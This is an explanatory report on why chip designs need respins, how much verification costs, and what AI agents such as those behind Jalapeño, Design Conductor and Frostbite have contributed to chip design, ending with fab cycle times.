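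The team confirmed this by changing the clock. The memory read and wrote data when the clock signal fell, so keeping the signal high longer gave the surrounding logic more time. Of 111 chips from a bad wafer, 83 failed a demanding test at 1.2 volts when the clock was high for 50% of each cycle, and only one failed when it was high for 60%.

Yet every simulation had shown that the signals would arrive on time, and the foundry had made the wafers within its promised limits. Ashmanskas and colleagues traced the contradiction to the memory block's timing model, which design tools use to determine how early each signal must arrive. Someone had produced the model by hand for an earlier generation of tools, and it was inaccurate. The designers had trusted it because the memory had worked in previous chips, including an earlier version of this one. Designers commonly reuse such "silicon proven" blocks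 without simulating them again.

The paper does not attribute the error to the foundry's description of its transistors, and a new simulation of the memory block's own circuit might well have exposed it before manufacture. Better reasoning and access to the circuit would therefore probably have been enough to catch the fault without a physical test. Access matters because suppliers often sell blocks without revealing the circuit inside, which designers need in order to simulate it.

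Foster checked whether analogue faults were concentrated on the newest processes, where foundries have the least data. Siemens EDA reports that 7 nanometres and below was the most common size reported, but it made up only about 16% of the cases. Almost every process size had analogue failures, including 150 nanometres and larger. Foundries have had many years to measure those older processes, so missing data about transistors probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Foster suspects that companies are putting more analogue circuits on digital chips before they have good methods for designing the combination.

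Ordinary simulation can miss faults that occur when signals cross between unsynchronised clocks, because it simplifies the crossing. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* cites the 2024 survey's finding that 95% of designs have two or more parts running on such clocks. If a signal from one part changes just as another part reads it, the receiving circuit can hover between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time, but RTL simulation normally shows a clean 0 or 1. Engineers have special tools to look for unsafe crossings. They can also add a physical effect to the model once they understand it. The MOSAIX team, for example, simulated the bit flips that radiation causes, which revealed 15% of the errors the team found.

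Simulation can still miss faults that depend on behaviour nobody has measured or can calculate accurately enough. Such behaviour is most likely on a new process, with new materials or in a new kind of package. A smarter designer might learn more from the first test wafers, but somebody would still have to make them.

### Variation in manufacture

No two copies of a chip are exactly alike, and sign-off checks are supposed to confirm that a design tolerates the expected variation. The ATLAS chip had so little margin that normal variation broke many copies. It passed its simulations only because the bad timing model overstated that margin.

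Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor, is a better-known example, but the cause of its fault is less clear. In August 2024 Nvidia disclosed that it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. It said that no functional changes were necessary, according to Quartz's *Nvidia's CEO says a design flaw in its new AI chip*, and it had already sent samples to customers. In October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed a design flaw that was "100% Nvidia's fault", as TechCentral's *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with TSMC help* (2024) reported. He said the chip was functional but its yield was low.

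Wccftech noted that earlier rumours had blamed the packaging technology of TSMC, the foundry. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* instead linked the flaw to the silicon processor die and reported that TSMC discovered it late in production. None of these accounts gives a physical mechanism, so it is unclear whether the flaw was avoidable. A more careful designer could have avoided it if Nvidia used a layout that TSMC already knew to be risky, but nobody could have looked up a weakness that first became visible on Blackwell wafers. Blackwell still shows that a chip needs more than correct logic to go into full production.

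Some variation consists of defects in individual chips. Design work can't predict which copies will have them, so the manufacturer has to test every chip. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes defective chips that passed the factory's tests and then produced wrong results in data centres without warning. Operators sent fewer than 10% of the defective chips they detected back to the makers for detailed analysis. Of the chips sent back, an estimated 29% had early-life failures, defects that develop soon after a chip enters service. A manufacturer can usually discard bad copies and keep the design, so these defects lead to a respin only if there are too many or if a design change would make them easier to catch.

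### How many respins could better reasoning prevent?

In the 2022 survey, 24% of projects succeeded the first time and 76% needed at least one respin. If logic flaws contributed to half of those respins, and the affected chips had no other serious faults, a designer who never made a logic error would have raised first-pass success to roughly 62%. The true figure would be lower, because some of those chips had other flaws and some of the logic flaws came from specifications that changed after work had begun.

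To do better than that, the designer would also have to prevent many of the analogue, power, clocking and yield problems. The ATLAS chip and the analogue failures on old processes suggest this is partly possible, since much of the physics was already known. Nobody has counted how many physical faults were detectable in advance, so the survey can't give a figure for all causes combined.

Designers can sometimes also prepare for what they don't know. The ATLAS chip had adjustable voltage regulators, and raising the supply from 1.2 to 1.25 volts brought yields on the worst wafers above 80% while increasing power use by only about 2.8%. Swapping two clock wires outside the chip added further margin. The team had been ready to scrap wafers or redesign the chip, but these changes made both unnecessary. It still had to test finished chips to learn which voltage to use.

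## Why does verification take half of a chip project?

Engineers could have caught many of the faults that led to respins by checking more before tape-out. Chip companies already spend about half of each project's time on verification. That share has hardly changed in twenty years, although the number of verification engineers on an average project has more than doubled.

Verification took a median of 50% of project time in 2007 and 55% in 2010, according to Siemens' *Part 4*, a chapter of the 2010 survey results. *Part 4* also points out that the 70% figure engineers often quote has no reliable origin. The average was 53% in 2018, little different from 2012, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, and Siemens EDA reports roughly half for 2026. Teams that mostly combine existing blocks spend little time on verification, while teams that write a lot of new RTL spend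 much more.

Staffing has changed more than the schedule. According to Siemens' *Part 8*, from the 2022 survey, the peak number of designers on a chip project grew by about 2.7% a year between 2007 and 2022, and the peak number of verification engineers by 6.2%. Over those fifteen years, that is about 50% more designers and nearly 150% more verification engineers. The average project now has about one verification engineer per designer, though processor teams often have five. The growth rates imply that the average was about 0.6 in 2007.

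Designers also spend 49% of their time on verification. If a project has as many verification engineers as designers, and the verification engineers do only verification, it takes about three quarters of their combined working time. With five verification engineers per designer, it takes more than 90%. The traditional figure of 70% may therefore be roughly right for labour, though it is too high for calendar time.

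### What a chip costs to design

The best-known estimates of chip design costs come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that IBS attributes about $314 million of the $725 million to software and $154 million to verification. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* compares IBS's estimates from 2014 and 2018. VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) gives a later series and credits it to executives at the chipmaker Marvell. That series probably also comes from IBS, because its total for a 2-nanometre chip is almost the same as the one Shilov reports.

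| Process | 2014 estimate | 2018 estimate | 2022 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $85 million | $51 million | $43 million |
| 16/14 nm | $310 million | $106 million | – |
| 7 nm | – | – | $249 million |
| 5 nm | – | $542 million | $449 million |
| 3 nm | – | – | $581 million |
| 2 nm | – | – | $724 million |

McKinsey's *Scaling AI in the sector that enables it* puts a 65-nanometre chip at $28 million and a 5-nanometre chip at about $540 million. The 5-nanometre figure is so close to the 2018 estimate that it is probably not independent evidence.

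For its 2-nanometre figure, IBS assumes that a company with no existing blocks designs a fairly large chip from scratch, without AI tools. Hardly anyone works that way, since large chipmakers reuse their own blocks and start-ups license them. Semiconductor Engineering adds that many early forecasters expected designs to keep growing until each filled the largest area a mask can print. IBS later cut its estimate for the 16/14-nanometre generation by two thirds. The first estimate may have been too high, or costs may have fallen as engineers learned to use the process.

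Actual spending has often been much lower. Innovium, a start-up that Marvell later bought, built its first chip with $150 million of funding. In 2014, when projections for the most advanced chips reached $300 million, Design & Reuse's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* put the real cost at $20–50 million for companies with plenty of blocks to reuse.

The upward trend is more believable than the dollar amounts. In the 2022 series, a 2-nanometre chip costs 17 times as much to design as a 28-nanometre one. Some of that difference will probably disappear as the newer processes mature. Verification makes up only about a fifth of the $725 million estimate, partly because IBS also counts the software that customers need to use the chip.

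### Why checking grows faster than design

A designer can make a chip much larger by copying parts of it. Foster calculated in 2017 that design productivity had risen by five orders of magnitude since 1985. His chart compares the number of transistors the industry produces with the number of electronic engineers, so it counts every manufactured copy of every chip. Copying parts within a design helps verification too, though less. Many AI chips are large arrays of identical arithmetic units, so they are simpler to check than their transistor counts suggest.

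A copied block may work alone and still fail when it shares memory, wiring or power with other blocks. Ten blocks form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of blocks roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might interact. Engineers can ignore pairs that share nothing, but they first have to identify them.

Operating modes increase the number of cases even faster. Ten features that can each be on or off give the verification team 1,024 combinations to consider, and an eleventh doubles that to 2,048.

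Foster wrote in 2020 that chips had acquired layers of requirements beyond their basic function, covering clocks, security, safety and hardware-software interaction. At the time, 17% of chip designs had at least eight embedded processors. Teams that followed a safety standard typically spent 30–40% of project time on safety work. The share of chip projects with security features rose from 54% in 2020 to 83% in 2024, according to Sigasi's account of the later survey. Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants, which may explain part of that rise.

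Larger designs also take longer to simulate. If doubling a design doubles both the number of tests and the time each one takes, the computing work quadruples. Semiconductor Engineering says that verification effort has not historically grown with the square of design size, although people in the industry often claim that it does. Teams avoid some of the growth by reusing tests from earlier chips. Rising processor speeds also used to help, but Foster notes that those gains have levelled off, which has pushed companies towards emulators.

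When a test fails, an engineer has to decide whether the fault is in the RTL, the test or the reference model, then find the cause, fix it and rerun the tests in case the fix broke something else. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026) describes rounds of millions of simulations that leave thousands of issues to sort. Debugging takes 47% of verification engineers' time, more than any other task, and managers can't predict how long it will take. In 2024, 75% of chip projects were behind schedule.

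The last faults take the most effort to find. Wong and colleagues write that 90% of the test cases go quickly, while the remaining 10% can require weeks of writing tests for rare situations. Engineers rely heavily on experience with earlier chips to know which situations to worry about. If a fault turns up after the team has frozen the RTL, the correction needs formal approval, new verification and another equivalence check.

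### Why better methods did not raise the success rate

According to Siemens EDA, designs grew more complex over the past twenty years, but verification teams roughly kept pace by becoming more disciplined and adopting coverage measurement, formal verification and emulation. Respins continued, and first-pass success stayed near 30%. Foster suspects that verification is no longer keeping pace. In Siemens' commentary on the 2026 results, he asks whether the range of things a team must verify has expanded faster than the usual idea of verification.

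This account is plausible but hard to test, because the survey has no single measure of complexity. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the effort per chip would grow by 25% a year, or nearly thirtyfold in fifteen years. Verification teams grew only about two and a half times. Either the complexity of typical projects must have grown much more slowly than estimated, or the productivity figure omits much of what reuse and computing contributed.

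Companies probably helped to keep complexity and skill in balance, since it seems unlikely that the two stayed balanced for so long by chance. When checking takes less effort, a company can find more faults in the same chip or attempt a more ambitious chip with the same risk of a respin. If its competitors attempt the more ambitious chip, it has little reason to choose the safer option.

If this explanation is right, the flat success rate does not mean that better methods failed. A team designing a 2010 chip today should need fewer respins than the original team, although nobody seems to have counted such cases. A superhuman designer would face the same choice, and could improve its odds of success on the first build by accepting a simpler and slower chip.

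### Would companies spend AI labour on harder chips?

By 2021, researchers had just shown that machine learning could arrange a chip's blocks in under six hours, a job that took people months. On an internet forum that year, an engineer who had worked on both physical layout and processor verification said they expected companies to spend the time saved on new designs instead of verification. The engineer thought this was mainly because of habit, but also because of business models and the skills engineers already had. If verification took eleven months instead of twelve, the engineer would use the extra month to revise the RTL or run more simulations, but a cut to six months might be worth paying for.

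Someone then asked whether verification could be automated within ten years. The engineer thought it definitely could not. Formal tools were improving only steadily, companies found them hard to adopt, and large chipmakers had their own decades-old ways of working.

Halfway to that deadline, the technical part of the forecast looks too pessimistic. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that all three leading design software companies have moved from AI assistants to agents that work alone for long periods. Synopsys (2026) says its agent runs the entire verification cycle and produces checked RTL up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage. An engineer at the processor company Tenstorrent says in a Cadence announcement that Cadence's agent cut verification time by up to a factor of four on three important blocks. Futurum's *Can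 Cadence Shorten Chip Design Timelines with ChipStack AI?* reports a roughly tenfold reduction in verification effort at the FPGA maker Altera.

These are the vendors' best cases, and three blocks are much easier to check than a complete chip. But agents already do much of the work that the engineer expected people to be doing in 2031.

The prediction about how companies would use the time has held up better. Futurum notes that Cadence's customers can either shorten their design schedules or keep the typical twelve months and attempt more. Companies that were already short of engineers have plenty of uses for extra labour.

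Very cheap AI labour could still change this pattern. A pass through the factory takes three to four months, so a company that would need three more months of checking may do as well to tape out and look for the remaining faults in silicon. If AI could do that checking in a week, a respin would take far longer than the checking needed to prevent it. Companies would then have a stronger reason to check thoroughly, even on ambitious chips. But AI could also keep checking while the factory made the first version, so a company in a hurry might still tape out early and plan for a second.

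### AI use and the falling success rate

The 2026 survey was the first in the series to report how many verification teams use AI. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* found that 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The most common uses were debugging, generating tests, and modelling and analysing coverage. The most commonly reported benefits were higher productivity and faster debugging.

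The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data, and trusting or understanding the results, rather than cost. The first is close to what the engineer predicted in 2021. But the survey's definition of AI was broad and could include optimisation methods that companies have used for years. The figures also cover both FPGA projects and chips with fixed circuits.

The same survey found a first-pass success rate of only 5%, but this doesn't show that AI fails to help. Most teams use AI for separate tasks, so the low rate mainly reflects projects in which people still connected and directed the work. Many chips that reached production by 2026 also went through most of their verification before the current agents existed. Since Siemens EDA has no earlier figures for AI use, the survey can't show whether teams improved after adopting it.

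Comparing teams within the 2026 survey wouldn't show whether AI helps either. If broad AI integration is as common among the 320 chip participants as in the whole sample, about 29 of them have it. At the average success rate, only one or two of them would have succeeded the first time. Teams with the hardest chips may also be the most eager to try AI, which would lower the success rate among AI users even if AI helped them. And if companies spend the time AI saves on harder chips, the overall success rate can fall even while AI catches more faults.

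The survey doesn't show that AI prevents respins, either, because a team can debug faster and still miss the same faults. Better evidence would come from giving similar designs to teams with and without AI and counting the faults each team missed.

### Which costs can AI turn into computing?

AI can already do some of the work of writing tests. In *Spec2Cov* (2026), a language model reads a chip's specification and writes tests, a simulator runs them, and the model uses the coverage report to write more. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports that this loop can reach full coverage on simpler designs but has much more trouble with complex ones. It concludes that the model still needs to understand the design and have a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

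*Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) shows why high coverage isn't enough. An AI agent raised coverage on three small designs to 100%, from starting points between 67% and 92%, within eight rounds each. But coverage measures only whether a test reached a certain state, and the data could still have been wrong on the way there. Vedantam therefore wrote checking code that didn't depend on the model. On one design's ordinary tests, this code found a clock-crossing error in Vedantam's own test code. Vedantam has not yet connected the checking code to the tests the AI wrote.

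Sorting failures, diagnosing faults and writing properties to prove are also mostly reasoning, so AI can take over more of this work as it improves. Software and verification together make up 65% of the IBS estimate for a 2-nanometre chip. If AI cut both by 90%, the total would fall from $725 million to about $304 million, plus the cost of the computing. McKinsey forecast earlier that AI might eventually cut chip companies' research and development costs by 28–32%.

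The computing could become a large expense. Frank Schirrmeister, then at the chip technology company Arteris, told Semiconductor Engineering that AI tools encourage engineers to explore more design options, and each option adds computing time. If an agent writes tests 50 times faster, engineers also need computers to run those tests. NVIDIA reports that its new Vera processor runs selected simulation and formal verification work up to 1.5 times faster, a much smaller gain.

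AI computation can't replace measurements of a new manufacturing process, decisions that customers haven't made yet, or physical masks and wafers. Human approval also takes time. AMD still requires established checks and human oversight for AI-assisted work, though a company that came to trust the AI could reduce the human oversight.

Licence fees for outside blocks are harder to classify. An AI could write replacements and save the fees, but the company would then have to verify the new blocks from scratch, and they would have no record of working in earlier chips.

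## What chips have AI systems designed, and have any been built?

AI agents can now take a simple processor from a written specification to a finished layout in half a day, but few of their designs have been manufactured. Among the best-known AI designs of 2026, OpenAI's Jalapeño is the only one with published measurements from manufactured silicon, and AI worked on only part of it. The others exist only as layout files or run on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs).

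### AI-designed circuits in a manufactured chip

Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs AI models that have already been trained. OpenAI did the core design with help from Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was a record for an advanced chip of this kind. It credited Broadcom's expertise, close collaboration between its own hardware and software teams, and its AI models, which had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". The top of the announcement gives nine months as the time from design to production, but at that point OpenAI had only engineering samples.

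The nine months probably leave out some early planning. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that work began with hiring in mid-2024 and that tape-out followed about 16 months later, in November 2025. Nine months before that tape-out would be February 2025.

In November 2026 OpenAI said its models had redesigned arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño's vector units, which work on lists of numbers, and in its matrix units, which do the large multiplications that AI models need. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's engineers started in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder saved about as much area at the same speed. OpenAI estimates that the changes shrank the logic in the vector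 units by about 13% and in the matrix units by about 10%. Shan and colleagues had reported 8% for the vector units in August.

OpenAI says that tests of the finished chip confirmed the improvements, so AI-designed circuits have worked in first silicon at least once. Arithmetic is a favourable case because the specification doesn't change during the project and the correct answer is always known, so engineers can compare a new multiplier with the old one on as many inputs as they like. OpenAI's engineers also chose the architecture around these circuits.

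OpenAI has since used the same approach on AMD's flagship graphics processor. Its models rewrote the RTL of important blocks, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily, and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture, which should provide a second test in silicon.

### Did Jalapeño's first version succeed?

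By June, samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the intended clock frequency and power. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, a report from the industry's August conference, gives the frequency as 1.70 GHz, which OpenAI planned to raise to 1.80 GHz. Shan and colleagues visited the laboratory and watched the chip run a public benchmark. The models' scores on a set of school mathematics problems matched their scores on Nvidia chips, which suggests Jalapeño was calculating correctly. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems.

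All these results came from A0, the first version, so the first build worked in the plain sense. But by August a revised version, B0, was already in the factory. Shan and colleagues put its gain in performance per watt at roughly 25%. It also has much better circuits for recording what the chip is doing, which were limited on A0. It is unclear whether B0 also corrects any faults.

If OpenAI uses B0 for volume production, Jalapeño will count as a first-pass failure under Siemens EDA's definition, even though A0 met its frequency and power targets. Shan and colleagues say that the electricity supply to its data centres limits OpenAI more than money does, so a 25% gain per watt could justify a respin of a chip that has no faults.

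Neither version had gone into service by August. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deployment with a limited number of systems by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called this stage "small prototype development", All About Circuits reported. He expected production to ramp up in 2027 and reach full output in the first half of 2028.

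AI also helped after the chips arrived. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped engineers add three AI models that were not in the original production plan and get them running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' code. Faster programming like this should shorten bring-up.

### Complete designs that exist only as layouts

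Design Conductor, an agent from the start-up Verkor, took a simple processor from specification to layout without human help (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor*, 2026). The processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction standard. People gave the agent a 219-word specification, with targets for clock rate and average clock cycles per instruction, and access to Spike, a standard simulator of RISC-V processors. After 12 hours it had produced several layouts. The best reached 1.48 GHz in timing analysis, against a target of 1.6 GHz, and scored about as well on a benchmark as an Intel Celeron from 2011.

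Much as a human team would, the agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and built and tested each module. It then ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the register values and memory accesses with Spike's. One comparison exposed a fault in how the design handled jumps. When a program jumps to another place in the code, the processor has to discard instructions it has already fetched. The new design executed one of them and stored a wrong value. The agent traced the error through the simulation records and corrected the RTL.

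The agent also made mistakes that an experienced engineer would probably have avoided. It sometimes treated RTL as ordinary software, in which one line runs after another, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. When a design missed its timing target, the agent started a major restructuring before looking for simpler causes. It recovered because the layout tools reported the actual delays. Krishna and colleagues found that without a target for cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor, so whoever wrote the specification had to know which targets mattered.

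The paper does not report what the run cost. Verkor stopped the run after the agent had used a certain number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The company designed the system to keep working towards a goal over many tens of billions of tokens.

No factory could make this processor from the existing layout, because the agent used ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but doesn't describe any foundry's real one. The task may also have been easier than it looks, since open RISC-V designs are available online and the underlying models may have been trained on them. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) mentions this objection and reports that a later version of the agent spent about 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data that a language model stores while it writes. Few public designs for such a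 chip probably exist, so copying is a weaker explanation for that result.

Copying is an even weaker explanation for Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) says that the start-up's agents worked on everything from the compiler and instruction set to the final layout. People chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026).

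Architect Labs reports that its agents' design achieves 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core. The figure was 3.83 on the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning (Downing, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, 2026). If 4.59 is a simple average over all 25 programs, the figure for the ten tuning programs was about 5.7. The agents therefore fitted the design to the tuning programs to some extent, but most of the advantage carried over to the others.

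These are pre-silicon results, so the power figures depend on models of the transistors and wires. Verkor's processor was checked against Spike, which other people had written, so a misunderstanding by the agent was likely to show up as a mismatch. Frostbite lacks this advantage because a reference model for a brand-new instruction set probably comes from the same project as the design, and the same misunderstanding could appear in both.

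### Designs running on reprogrammable chips

Three other projects have tested their designs on FPGAs. Redwood, an earlier chip from Architect Labs, is an accelerator for running AI models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its AI system then produced all the RTL, tests, proofs, firmware and drivers in under two weeks, which seems to exclude the time spent writing the specification. Every block exceeded 95% coverage. A version called Redwood Nano runs language models on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz.

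According to the company's press release, the first RTL it moved from simulation to the FPGA contained "zero bugs". This can only mean that nobody has found any, and no outside group has confirmed the result. If it is true, the logic worked on its first physical test, which is the kind of result the strong claim predicts for faults that reasoning can find.

Architect Labs reported that Redwood has 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, at a little over half the power. It measured the Jetson's figures but projected Redwood's for a chip made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process. The FPGA can show how many clock cycles a task takes, but the Samsung chip's clock rate and power consumption have to be estimated with models until someone makes one.

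*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that extended a simple processor while a person set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work. The record lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and only four runs on the FPGA board. The agents did most of their trial and error on a computer and used the board to measure performance.

Unlike most announcements, *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* includes the failures. Its team logged 232 tasks over six months. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, and a developer reviewed all of their output before using it. About half of the tracked edits needed correction. The models succeeded in 72% of the tasks overall, with rates ranging from 85% for documentation to 50% for integration and bring-up.

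The models were least successful on the tasks closest to the hardware. They completed 27 of 52 tasks (52%) in synthesis, optimisation, integration and bring-up, compared with 139 of 180 other tasks (77%). The paper attributes the gap to missing information. In one case, an old command survived a reset and stalled about one data transfer in twenty. The fault stayed hidden for weeks because the test program automatically restarted the stalled transfers. In ten logged episodes, the AI gave a confident, plausible but wrong diagnosis.

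Tasks near the hardware may be harder anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing information. But missing information fits the stalled transfers well as an explanation. Rereading the RTL couldn't have revealed what was left in a register on the board, so better instruments would have helped more than a better theory. With the developer's corrections, the finished accelerator passed 779,945 checks in a row.

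### What an FPGA prototype leaves untested

An FPGA contains a grid of small lookup tables joined by programmable switches. Software translates a design's RTL into settings for the tables and switches, and the FPGA then carries out the same logic as the planned chip. An FPGA running at 250 MHz is five times as fast as the fast emulators that Wong and colleagues describe. It runs about 22 trillion cycles a day, as many as a 2 GHz chip runs in three hours. An FPGA is therefore good at exposing rare logic faults and mismatches between hardware and software.

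The final chip has different gates and wires from the FPGA, so every signal takes a different time to arrive. A signal has 4 nanoseconds to reach its destination at the FPGA's 250 MHz, but only about 0.6 at Jalapeño's 1.70 GHz. A design that works on the FPGA may therefore be far too slow for the final chip's clock speed, and engineers have only the foundry's models to predict this.

Power is just as hard to test on an FPGA prototype. The FPGA's programmable switches use much more energy than fixed wires, and its maker designed the grid that powers them, so the prototype can't show where the new chip's voltage will drop too far. It also provides no information about the new chip's yield, because the FPGA's maker has already tested its own chips and discarded the defective ones.

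An FPGA prototype also would not have revealed the slow memory blocks in CERN's ATLAS chip, because it would have used the FPGA's own memory blocks and probably worked perfectly. FPGA prototypes also leave out a chip's custom analogue circuits, which are a common source of respins.

An FPGA can also create problems that the final chip wouldn't have. The cryptographic accelerator filled 98.5% of its FPGA's logic blocks, and the crowding made some signals arrive late during bring-up. The team fixed this by trying other placements. With a custom chip, it could have added a little area instead.

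### Small designs sent to a factory

Academic groups have been sending small chip designs made with AI to factories for several years. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), a system worked out the logic of a processor from examples of inputs and outputs in under five hours. An equivalent human design took about 5,000 hours of labour. The AI's processor could run Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. According to the cryptography paper, two earlier AI designs reached tape-out: QiMeng, from the group behind the 2023 processor, and Chip-Chat, a small processor that researchers wrote in conversation with GPT-4.

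Reaching tape-out doesn't show that a chip works, and some published results come from layouts. *PrefixLLM* (2024) describes an 8-bit adder that went through Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one chip. In the layout files, the AI's version took up 10.6% less area and needed 11.8% less wiring than a standard design.

The largest recent batch comes from a student competition described in *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026), in which eleven designs passed sign-off for manufacture on a 130-nanometre process, a generation more than twenty years old. The best two were a communication controller and an encryption accelerator, each attached to a RISC-V processor, with clock rates of 71 and 57 MHz. Students used a language model to write and revise the RTL, and design tools determined which revisions were acceptable. Mentors and professional engineers finished nine of the eleven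 designs. The paper explicitly denies that a language model designed a correct chip by itself.

### How much design time does AI save?

The cases differ in how much people did and in how far each design has got.

| Design | What people did | Time | Most realistic test | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | Architecture and much of the design | 9 months to tape-out | Running AI models on the chip | Samples; volume production from 2027 |
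| Verkor's processor | 219-word specification | 12 hours | Simulation against Spike | None |
| Redwood | Specification by two architects | Under 2 weeks | Running AI models on an FPGA | None |
| Frostbite | Choice of 25 test programs | Not stated | Pre-silicon tests | None |
| Cryptographic accelerator | Tasks, decisions and review | 6 months | 779,945 checks on an FPGA | FPGA only |
| Student designs | Prompts, choices and finishing work | Not stated | Sign-off | Submitted for manufacture |

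The times aren't directly comparable because the chips differ so much in size. Verkor's layout is a square 70 micrometres wide, and it leaves out the fast memory that a working processor needs. The largest area that a mask can normally print, 858 square millimetres, would hold about 175,000 copies of it. Jalapeño's main die roughly fills that area, and it also has to exchange data with stacks of memory and thousands of other chips.

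Verkor's team expects agents to let companies tape out the most complex designs in three to six months instead of the usual 18 to 36, though Verkor sells the agent and so has a reason to be optimistic. In a test on a much larger processor, the agent could fix logic and timing faults but needed guidance from experienced architects to get good results. Still, the forecast is not absurd, because OpenAI took nine months with models that are now far out of date.

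It is hard to say how much of Jalapeño's speed came from AI, because nobody has had a similar team build a similar chip without it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the effect of the models on the schedule "was very surprising to us". Shan and colleagues agree AI made a real difference, but they also credit generous spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team. The AMD project offers a slightly better comparison, because OpenAI says its models made about a year's usual progress on existing blocks in less than five months, which would be a speed-up of at least 2.4 times on one part of the job.

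As agents take over the reasoning, the running time of the design tools becomes a larger share of the remaining design time. Architect Labs says that its system can turn a changed specification into verified hardware in under 48 hours, except for tests of the whole chip, which take as long as the tools need. Agents may learn to use those tools better. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reported that the two companies are developing a specialised model to operate them. Even an agent that wasted no runs would have to wait for the necessary runs to finish, and then for the factory to make the chip.

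### What do these designs say about first-pass success?

Examples of AI chip design provide much less evidence about first-pass success than about design time. Jalapeño shows that a chip with AI-designed parts can work on the first build, but it is a single case. Broadcom also has decades of experience with such chips and would have had a fair chance of first-pass success without AI. Companies have little reason to publicise designs they abandon, so the announced successes can't be used to calculate a success rate.

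The evidence is better for the logic. The design by Verkor's agent matched an independent simulator on every program in its final tests, and Redwood reportedly ran on an FPGA at the first attempt. These results support the view that AI can find many logic faults without building a chip. Verkor's agent still relied on trial and error. It wrote faulty RTL, ran it, and corrected it, and it carried two ways of handling branches through to a full layout to compare them. It did this on a computer, where each round takes hours instead of months. Under the weak claim, this is how a fast designer could get by with fewer physical builds.

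No published case tests the timing, power and yield of a wholly AI-designed chip on an advanced process. The eleven student designs could provide a small test with a known number of attempts, but even if all of them worked, the true success rate could still be as low as about 76%, at 95% confidence. People finished most of those designs, and the process is old and well understood, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence about a chip like Jalapeño. AMD's next processors will be a harder test of AI-written circuits, but only of the blocks that the AI rewrote.

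## How long does it take to build and test a chip, and can it be shortened?

Even when an AI agent finishes a layout in half a day, it takes months to find out whether the chip works. Most of that wait is fab cycle time, the time a wafer spends in the factory. Wafers usually move through the factory in lots of 25. In 2017, Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reported that an advanced process has 600 to more than 1,000 steps. EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, quotes a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association figure of up to 1,400 steps.

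### Counting the days

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each mask, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, projects the mask's pattern onto it, and then etches, deposits or implants material. Managers measure speed in days per mask layer, which covers all of these steps. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that factories average 1 to 1.5 days per layer and that the best take 0.8. Other estimates that EmbeddedRelated collected from 2010 onwards reach 2.5 days.

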